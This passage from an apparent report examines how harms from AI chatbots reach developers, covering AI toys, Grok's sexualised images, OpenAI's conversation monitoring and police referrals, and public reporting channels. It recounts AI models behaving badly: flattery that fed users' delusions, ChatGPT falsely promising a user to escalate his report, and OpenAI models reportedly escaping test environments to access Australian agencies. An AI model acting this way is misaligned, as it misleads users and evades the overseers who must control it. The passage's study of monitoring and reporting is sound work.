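The threat reports are much less useful for measuring delay. At least one of the "Godsin" articles was online by 11 December 2025, and OpenAI published its findings in February 2026, but it gives no date for Meta's lead or its own ban. OpenAI says it disrupted the Poipet network "earlier this year" but doesn't date WhatsApp's lead. The Burke Institute's website dates from February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI's report, and nothing shows when any company first noticed the campaign. The remedy in these cases was to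 ban accounts. In the Poipet case OpenAI also made it harder for the users to return, but it reports no change to the model.

### The toy bear and its two models

A company that builds on someone else's model is well placed to notice problems with the model's behavior, because it chooses the system prompt, may keep the conversations, and is the first to hear customers' complaints. But apart from a legal duty on some deployers, it has little reason to tell the developer about a problem with its own product, particularly if the developer might respond by ending its access to the model.

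Outside testers can help identify which model gave a harmful answer, as they did with FoloToy's bear Kumma. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the consumer group PIRG bought four AI toys and was able to test only three of them fully. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and with that model it told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. But the owner could choose another model through a web page, and the bear explained step by step how to light a match when it was running Mistral Large, made by the French company Mistral. Much of the later coverage mentioned only OpenAI. Suspending FoloToy's access to GPT-4o did nothing about Mistral's model, and a parent reporting the match answer would have needed to know which model the bear was using at the time.

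Before the findings came out, PIRG's testers asked OpenAI for its position on other companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI referred them to its usage policies, which require those companies to keep minors safe, and said it monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues do not say whether they named Kumma in that exchange. The report was under embargo until 13 November. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025), PIRG published a statement on 14 November that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy. Futurism also dates OpenAI's confirmation to that day. The NPR story that Michigan Public (2025) carried on 20 November implied a date a few days later.

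According to the public record, the suspension came one day after publication. It is less clear why OpenAI's own monitoring had not led to a suspension earlier. One plausible reason is that a request from a toy looks much like a request from any other app. When PIRG's adult testers steered the teddy bear towards sex, the text OpenAI received may have looked like an adult's conversation, with nothing to show that a toy would speak the reply.

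It is also unclear whether the suspension kept FoloToy from using OpenAI's models. When FoloToy put the bear back on sale later that month, it said it had strengthened its content moderation and child-safety rules, which a deployer can do without changing the model. Its website named the Chinese platform Coze as the source of the chatbot, yet Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the models customers could select. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 when PIRG published a follow-up report in March 2026, but OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy could be misdescribing its product or could have opened an account under another name.

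A new account would not have been hard to get. PIRG's testers signed up as customers of five developers, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked them no substantive questions about what they were building. Only Anthropic asked how they planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors. The testers built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online that claimed to run on Gemini. If a developer doesn't know which of its customers make toys, it can't warn the other toy makers when it learns of a fault in one toy.

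### Grok and X under one owner

The case of Grok's sexualised images had almost none of these gaps. xAI, which makes Grok, had bought the platform X in March 2025. In late December that year, X made it easy to edit pictures with Grok, and users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok's account posted the results publicly, and some of them showed children. Anyone viewing the thread could see the original photograph, the request, the altered picture and the name of the AI that made it. The images could therefore be attributed to Grok immediately, whereas attribution in the Lancaster school case has taken more than three years.

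The first known harm and the first complaints on X both date from late December 2025. Since X and xAI were one company, a complaint to the platform was also a notice to the developer. On 2 January 2026 Grok's account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". In the next few days X warned that it would punish users who prompted Grok to make illegal content, treating the problem as misuse by individuals. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted the company on 5 January. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users, the first widely reported restriction. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. Reporters found that the separate Grok app could still make such images.

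The first restriction came about a week and a half after the first complaints, and the broader block came several days later. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day of PIRG's report. The two cases are not fully comparable, because cutting off one small customer is far easier than changing a popular feature, and the Kumma response is timed from a finished investigation instead of the first bad answer. Still, because X and the tool had the same owner, no time was needed to identify the model and find someone to tell, and the remaining delay was the company's own. An independent platform faced with the same flood of pictures could have blocked the tool while its developer worked on a repair, but for X that would have meant blocking its owner's product.

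### Complaints to model-hosting sites

A complaint about a downloadable model can also go to the site that hosts it, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. This is one of the few ways to make a complaint that identifies the exact file at fault. Moderators check the model and its description against the site's rules, and can restrict access to the model or remove it. Reporting a model through the menu on its Hugging Face page opens a public discussion there, which the uploader can see.

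However, the uploader is often not the developer. Many of the models people complain about are small add-ons that someone has trained on photographs of one person to make a general image model produce that person's likeness. If the host removes the add-on, the developer of the general image model may never hear about it.

Models removed from one site can also reappear on another. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 such models, many of them re-uploaded after Civitai took them down. Even when a developer withdraws its own model, the effect is limited. Runway removed its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, and other users soon had copies on the same site.

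## What developers find in their own logs and when they warn police

A developer that runs its own model can search users' conversations for harms without waiting for a school, clinic or platform to report them. The best-documented cases concern ChatGPT. OpenAI has described how it searches conversations, and some of the details it left out have come from lawsuits and former employees.

### From an automated flag to a police referral

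OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching to scan what users write and how they behave. When these tools flag a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the surrounding messages and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. When OpenAI bans a user, it may also ban their other accounts, and it tries to stop them from opening new ones.

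In a limited number of cases, staff investigate further, assessing the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI makes a law-enforcement referral, which means it tells the police about a user without being asked. The user need not have mentioned a target, a method and a time.

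Conversations about self-harm are handled differently. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get an alert if the software and a reviewer detect signs of acute distress. The alerts don't always work. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on such failures in October.

Human review is a likely bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

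Almost every step in this sequence deals with the user. OpenAI says it also improves its models based on what it observes, but it doesn't describe a step where reviewers send bad answers to the people who train the model. The pupil in the invented case broke no rule by asking about a fast, so software that looks for rule-breakers could easily miss her conversation.

### What OpenAI's investigators were looking for

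*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that in early 2025 the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but that nobody was yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

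OpenAI's investigators did find the kinds of misuse they were looking for. The company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when its public threat reports began, and October 2025, including networks involved in scams, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns (Nimmo, 2025). The user is the adversary in all of these cases, whereas a person whose delusion ChatGPT is encouraging looks more like a satisfied customer.

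OpenAI had some reason to look for signs of harm sooner. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

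In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders at the company received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The emails were one of the first signs of trouble that year, and Altman asked a few colleagues to investigate.

OpenAI had tools that could have found such conversations. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words from the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded in May 2025 that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, found that the company's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This does not show that OpenAI was running those tools on his account at the time. When Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, the chatbot promised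 to escalate the conversation for review, but it had no way to do so. His complaint was then in OpenAI's logs, but nobody had reported it.

### The April 2025 update

The update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. In a trial with a small share of users, people preferred the new version and were more likely to come back daily, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) uses that term for a model's tendency to please the user, which can include validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive acts. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

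Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. OpenAI released the update anyway because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

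OpenAI began releasing a new version of ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that it was praising everything. When one user asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first change came three days after the release began, and the withdrawal was complete after about five. Few reports from schools or clinics could produce a response that quickly. In this case the fault was obvious, and thousands of people could see it at the same time.

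The withdrawal did not solve the larger problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. That version remained the default that spring and summer, when Ms A was probably talking to ChatGPT about her brother. In August, about five months after the March emails describing the problem, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions.

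### How many users show signs of distress

After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI began looking for signs of distress in users' conversations. In October 2025, it estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that more than 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week (ABC7 News, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*).

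These numbers are far larger than the few dozen patients that researchers found in psychiatric records, but those researchers counted only people whose symptoms a chatbot may have worsened. OpenAI counted people whose messages contained possible signs of illness, whatever the cause. Its percentage is also so small that a slight error in the method would change it greatly. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in every 2,000 healthy users, those false alarms alone would amount to about 0.05% of all users.

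The true figure could also be higher. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. The sample was also taken after GPT-5 replaced the more flattering model, so it doesn't measure how many people were affected in the spring of 2025. The 2025 percentage may not hold for the models people use now, either.

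OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide than GPT-4o on a test of 630 examples. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who helped compare the two models, also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since improved its safeguards for long conversations.

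### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack wounded 27 others, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

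OpenAI did monitor for violence, and its software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that reviewers had considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", which a referral then required.

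Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed it. Staff found the account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who police Tumbler Ridge, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

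O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered it today. She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that at least part of the change came before the shooting. If so, the closed June 2025 case may already have met OpenAI's criteria for calling the police before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts that staff had banned under the old criteria. Rechecking the most serious of those bans would have taken much less work than scanning every new conversation.

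OpenAI and the victims' lawyers disagree about how the company reached its decision in 2025. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat against real people and recommended calling the RCMP, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that department was involved, and denied that political or public relations concerns played any part. In the denial Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral, and no court has yet tested the plaintiffs' allegation.

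#### What the local police knew

Police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had sometimes taken Van Rootselaar to hospital for assessment under the Mental Health Act, DW reported. A couple of years before the attack, officers had seized guns from the house. They returned the guns after someone successfully petitioned a court, according to Global News (2026).

The RCMP knew about the hospital visits and the guns, and OpenAI knew about the conversations. An officer who received a report about the account could have connected the two, which nobody at OpenAI could do. This is a good reason to refer some cases to police that seem ambiguous from the chat alone.

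A call to the police would have given them a chance to intervene, but nobody can know whether they would have succeeded. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", but police already had serious warnings about the household, and they say they had never seized the two guns she is believed to have used. Eight months also passed between the ban and the attack.

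In this case, unusually, OpenAI detected a problem and responded before the first known harm. Its own software flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, and OpenAI banned the account that month. The attack followed on 10 February 2026. Police already knew of her mental health problems, but OpenAI first told them about her ChatGPT use after the attack. On 28 April, OpenAI said it had also strengthened ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs across long conversations.

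#### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI on 9 March (Associated Press, 2026). Seven suits followed in April and 30 more on 2 September, from pupils, teachers and others who had been at the school. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

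The province announced its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. The suit accuses OpenAI of negligence for not alerting the police and of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province wants to recover its costs, including the cost of a new school. Lee, a lawyer who has written about the case, considers failure to warn a real but difficult legal theory, and a new one when applied to an AI company.

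OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' claims. In September it argued that the claims belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. By November it was also arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge in the spring for not alerting the police.

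The province had asked for the chat logs but was refused. On 3 December, US federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that they be released on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the ongoing police investigation, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. Corley said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI's letter to the minister had dealt mostly with the user and the police, whereas the logs should also let outsiders judge the model.

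### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. The company published the figure on 30 October and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what it left out:

- the countries and agencies that received the referrals
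- the number that concerned threats to specific people
- the number that led to arrests or charges
- the total for any earlier quarter
- the number of users or conversations from which the cases came

Without an earlier total, nobody outside the company can tell how much the more flexible criteria changed.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make about 400 voluntary referrals in six months, roughly half the number of requests it receives. It also sent 126,597 mandatory reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, though illegal images are usually easier to recognise than plans to cause harm.

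OpenAI linked to news about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil as evidence that referrals work. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He would have been arrested around 20 June, before the third quarter began, so he is probably not one of the 200.

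His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the police couldn't tell whether he raised the idea of violence or was responding to a suggestion from ChatGPT, and anyone looking for a fault in the model would not have seen its replies.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and data on how well the safeguards work. The company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or error rates. It announced the report together with new limits on ChatGPT, including less detail about past mass attacks for everyone and less practical information about weapons for teenagers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that since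 July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes a teenager's account over violence.

### Where to set the threshold

Tumbler Ridge is the obvious argument for calling the police sooner. People who plan violence may never type a target and a date, and the police may know things that make a vague conversation alarming. If the developer only bans the person, they can also move to a new account or another company's chatbot, and the developer that saw the warning signs can no longer see what they do. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats, because the only people who now examine their safety systems are those who profit from them.

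False alarms are the main practical objection. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 800 people, is planning an attack, and monitoring catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. It would correctly flag 720 people and wrongly flag about 80,000, so more than 99% of the people flagged would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but any search for something this rare has the same problem. Human reviewers can remove most of the false flags, but a lower threshold would pass more of them to the police. School monitoring software has already led to the arrest of a 13-year-old over a joke.

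Another objection is privacy, since a company has to read more of what its users write in order to report more of it. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, points out that the same standard would presumably apply to email, text messages and documents in cloud storage, and so to nearly everything people write.

A low threshold for warning police could also deter people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and might tell neither if the conversation could lead to a police visit. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. This deterrent matters most for teenagers, many of whom use chatbots for mental health support without telling an adult.

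Geist accepts that in hindsight a report about Van Rootselaar would have been better than a ban alone. But he thinks governments should begin with transparency, and he notes that a minister had to summon OpenAI's executives to learn the company's rules. He would require companies to publish their standards for escalating cases and yearly totals of what they disclose to police. If the standards then proved too strict, governments could write uniform ones.

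This is a sensible order, because legislators can't choose a better threshold without knowing how the present one performs. They would need to know how often police found a real danger after a referral, and how often someone a company had banned but not referred went on to hurt somebody. Yearly totals would not show either. For the first number, the police would have to report back to the company.

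### Searching for problems that nobody has named

Developers can only build a classifier for a problem they have already thought of, such as threats or self-harm. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI tried to find failures that nobody had anticipated. A reasoning model, which Sheahan calls an AI judge, searches past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. The conversations come from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The judge then checks whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, quotes the evidence and rates the severity from 0 to 7. The software groups similar failures so that researchers can see patterns.

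Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. In two of these, the judge found the fault without needing a complaint from the user. In one, a user who had just felt an earthquake asked where it was centred, and ChatGPT insisted on a different earthquake from an out-of-date source. In the other, a user asked for a small program to delete some data from a spreadsheet, and the program ChatGPT wrote deleted entire rows.

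As a check, Sheahan compared the patterns for three models and found differences that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's colder tone. More capable AI models were also better judges on a test set that experts had labelled. GPT-5 found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms than o3, an earlier reasoning model, and o3 did better than the older o1.

The method depends on the user becoming unhappy, so it can miss some of the worst cases. People liked the sycophantic update. Someone who is becoming convinced they have made a great discovery may sound more and more delighted, and the pupil who asked about a fast ended her conversation with "thanks". A search for sudden elation or very long sessions might find some of these people, but someone would again have to name the problem in advance. The method also misses conversations that users have kept out of OpenAI's training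 data, and any harm that happens after the chat ends.

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, sorts conversations by topic. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group, so analysts can browse the groups without reading the conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam with prompts that looked harmless individually. To protect privacy, Clio discards small groups, so it is better at finding a common problem than a single dangerous conversation.

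### Access to Australian agencies

When a developer's own models cause the harm, its records may be the best evidence of what happened. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed Australian agencies in June. That month The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that security was inadequate. The executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule.

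The first known harm in the Australian case happened in June, and the public learned of it about three months later. It is unclear when OpenAI's staff first saw the access in their own records, what they changed as a result, or whether the agencies had noticed anything before the company came forward. An agency that did notice would have seen an intruder on its network but had little evidence that the intruder was an AI model or of which company was running it.

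## Telling a developer directly, through the press or through the courts

A developer cannot see what happens after a chat ends, so it learns of many harms only if someone outside the company reports them. Users can press a report button in the chatbot. People who don't use the product can fill in a web form or write to a safety email address. Researchers can submit certain flaws to a bug bounty, a programme that pays for useful discoveries. Police can demand a user's records through a separate channel for legal requests. Some people go to a journalist or a lawyer instead.

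### What the five developers accept

The report button is the best of these channels for attribution, because it sits under the answer being reported. OpenAI says ChatGPT users tap the thumbs-down symbol, then "Select an issue" and "Safety or Legal concern". According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, feedback on its chatbot Gemini includes the prompts and answers from the conversation, so staff don't have to work out which answer the user means. But only someone with access to the conversation can press the button. The school counsellor in the invented case doesn't have that access, and the pupil won't find OpenAI's or Google's button inside a homework app made by another company.

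A school or clinic therefore depends on the channels in this table.

| Developer | Channel for outsiders | Can a school or clinic file without an account? | Reply promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public web form | Yes | Confirmation of receipt |
| Anthropic | Safety email address and web forms | Yes | None |
| Google | Form for illegal content | Yes, but other feedback on Gemini requires signing in | None for Gemini feedback |
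| Meta | Privacy form for posted photos and videos | Only as the person's legal representative | None |
| xAI | Form for non-consensual intimate images | Yes, if authorised to represent the person shown | Notice of the outcome |

OpenAI's *Report Content* form asks for a link to the content, if there is one, and for the specific law broken if the reporter thinks the content is illegal. A conversation on a pupil's phone has no link until she creates one by sharing it. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* says anyone can then report it without signing in. OpenAI promises to tell the content's owner if it takes action, but not the person who complained. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act*, updated in July 2026, gives a target of ten business days for reviewing reports. It also says that "trusted flaggers", organisations that work with OpenAI by agreement or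 under a law, can file reports from their work email addresses. A national hotline might obtain that status, but a single school probably would not.

Anthropic accepts safety reports from users and the public, and its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. The London doctors whose patient gave them his ChatGPT transcript could have met such a request, but the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning could not, because they never saw his conversation. Anthropic's *Online Safety Contacts* lists a separate email address for government authorities.

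On Gemini, a user with a school account can rate an answer but can't add comments or attach files. A pupil whom Gemini advised to fast could rate the answer as bad, but she couldn't explain that she had followed the advice and fainted. Google's trained reviewers may keep the conversation for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. This preserves the evidence for longer than many chat logs do, but the reviewers can't ask the user what happened next.

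Meta's form *Report a photo or video that violates your privacy* covers images that other people have posted on its AI apps, but not answers in a private chat. Parents can request removal for a child under 13, but those aged 13 to 17 generally have to file for themselves. A school dealing with a fake nude of a 15-year-old would have to ask her to complete the form. Meta has another form for reporting a source or link that Meta AI used in an answer, which would help with a misleading website but not with a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

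xAI makes the firmest promise. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) commits the company to removing reported intimate images within 48 hours, the same limit as in the Take It Down Act, and to telling the reporter the outcome. The promise covers the image and not the model that made it. For other problems, users can press a flag icon in Grok, according to Australia's eSafety, or contact the support team. In early 2026 xAI also had an email address for model safety issues such as jailbreaks.

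### Twenty reports and one reply

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's web form in September 2025. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. ChatGPT's answers included fictional suicide notes and a five-day plan of about 500 calories a day, which it said was unsafe without medical supervision.

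The next day the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers, one at a time. OpenAI replied once in the following two weeks, seven days after the reports. It didn't identify which report it was answering or address the harmful content.

Twenty reports from one account on one day are a small sample, and OpenAI could have acted on some of them without replying. The researchers also sometimes told ChatGPT that the material was for a presentation, which makes a few of its answers easier to defend. But without a reply, a counsellor can't tell whether the company fixed the fault, rejected the complaint or never read it, and has little reason to report the next case.

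Some reports may reach people who can change ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported content and apply filters to stop ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. The company doesn't describe a similar process for dangerous advice that came from the model itself.

Bug bounties have a better record of responding to reports, but they are meant for specialists. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That month OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty for problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers, for example, text that hijacks someone else's AI agent and makes it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI considers other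 flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Ms A's doctors would have struggled to meet that last condition, because ChatGPT's encouragement built up over a night and no single fix would obviously have prevented it.

### What the FLARE-AI survey found

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems to design their common reporting form. OpenAI ran two, Anthropic and Google ran one each, and the rest belonged to security coordinators, incident databases and other organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that they could report flaws to OpenAI or Anthropic, or which route applied to which flaw. Teachers and doctors are unlikely to know more about these routes.

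Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's vulnerability form, the CERT Coordination Center and the AI Incident Database. Nine have a way to make a report public, and eight have a process to share or coordinate reports with other organisations. These are counts of policies, though, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers actually publish reports or pass them to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

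Reporting forms range from seven fields on OpenAI's security bounty form to 53 on the form run by MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. More fields can speed up triage, but they discourage people from finishing, and a long form may still omit something important, such as the model version. Only the CERT and Google forms include a question about whether the problem is already public, which recipients said they need to know to set priorities. Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on CSAM within its reporting process, although Google directs people to its separate form for illegal content.

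OpenAI's Report Content form is the only one of the four developer forms in the survey meant for ordinary users, so it is the one a teacher is most likely to use. Of the 12 systems surveyed, it collects the fewest kinds of information and is the only one that offers none of the features above (anonymity, publication, sharing with other organisations and guidance on CSAM).

### One form for several recipients

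FLARE-AI would let someone write one report and send it to several organisations. Its opening questions about harm and bad intent sort each report into one of four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. The counsellor would answer yes on harm and probably no on intent, so the form would classify the case as a real-world incident and skip questions about an attacker's methods.

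Six fields are required, and a reporter who knows more can fill in up to 30. When the counsellor selects a product, the form shows the usage policies that may apply and suggests recipients. She can choose from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, and the software sends each one the report in a machine-readable format. She can also download the report and send it herself, since FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on its server by default. An optional session identifier would help the developer find the conversation in its logs.

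Child-safety experts suggested sending two parallel reports about CSAM. A hotline such as NCMEC would receive the evidence, and the developer would be told only which model was involved and that there was a CSAM risk. The FLARE-AI form takes a cautious approach and accepts neither report, so a developer would not learn through it that its image generator had produced illegal material.

A demonstration version is online, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports from it. Nobody has yet measured whether it increases the number of reports, speeds up triage or improves coordination. In early trials, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and asked for clearer terms and more "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through the AI supply chain to future work. The homework app could have such a flaw because it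 runs on another company's model.

The form also reflects the people who helped design it. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academic researchers, nine people from AI developers, six from incident databases and four from coordinating bodies such as CERT. One expert came from the child-protection group Thorn, but none came from schools, clinics or police forces. One of the form's six required fields is the name of the AI system. Security researchers usually know this, but a school may spend months trying to find out.

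### When a journalist asks

A journalist can sometimes obtain information that no complaint form would produce. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set rules for the company's chatbots. The rules had allowed a chatbot to describe a child's body as "a work of art" and to make demeaning statements about Black people, according to *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025). A parent who reported one of those answers would have assumed that the chatbot had malfunctioned, when it was following the company's rules.

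Meta changed the rules and later announced that it was training its AI not to engage with teenagers on such topics and limiting the characters they could talk to. Its spokesperson said these updates were "already in progress", PC Gamer reported. Companies often say after bad publicity that changes were already under way, and outsiders can rarely check whether this is true.

The press can also report on tests in which nobody is known to have been harmed. McQue (2026) described one such test in the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. It covered seven chatbots and was done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

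Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. The dispute is over which channel the testers used, which most reporting forms do not record. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI had acted before the story appeared. By 20 October it had added information from Democracy Works, which compiles voting rules with election officials, to ChatGPT in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

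The test identified no misled voters, so the first harm cannot be dated. The nonprofit found the errors in October, and the companies that responded knew about them by 2 November, when NPR published the story. The date of Microsoft's improvement is unclear. The election was on 3 November, so a correction made in response to the story would have come too late for anyone who had missed a registration deadline.

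### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

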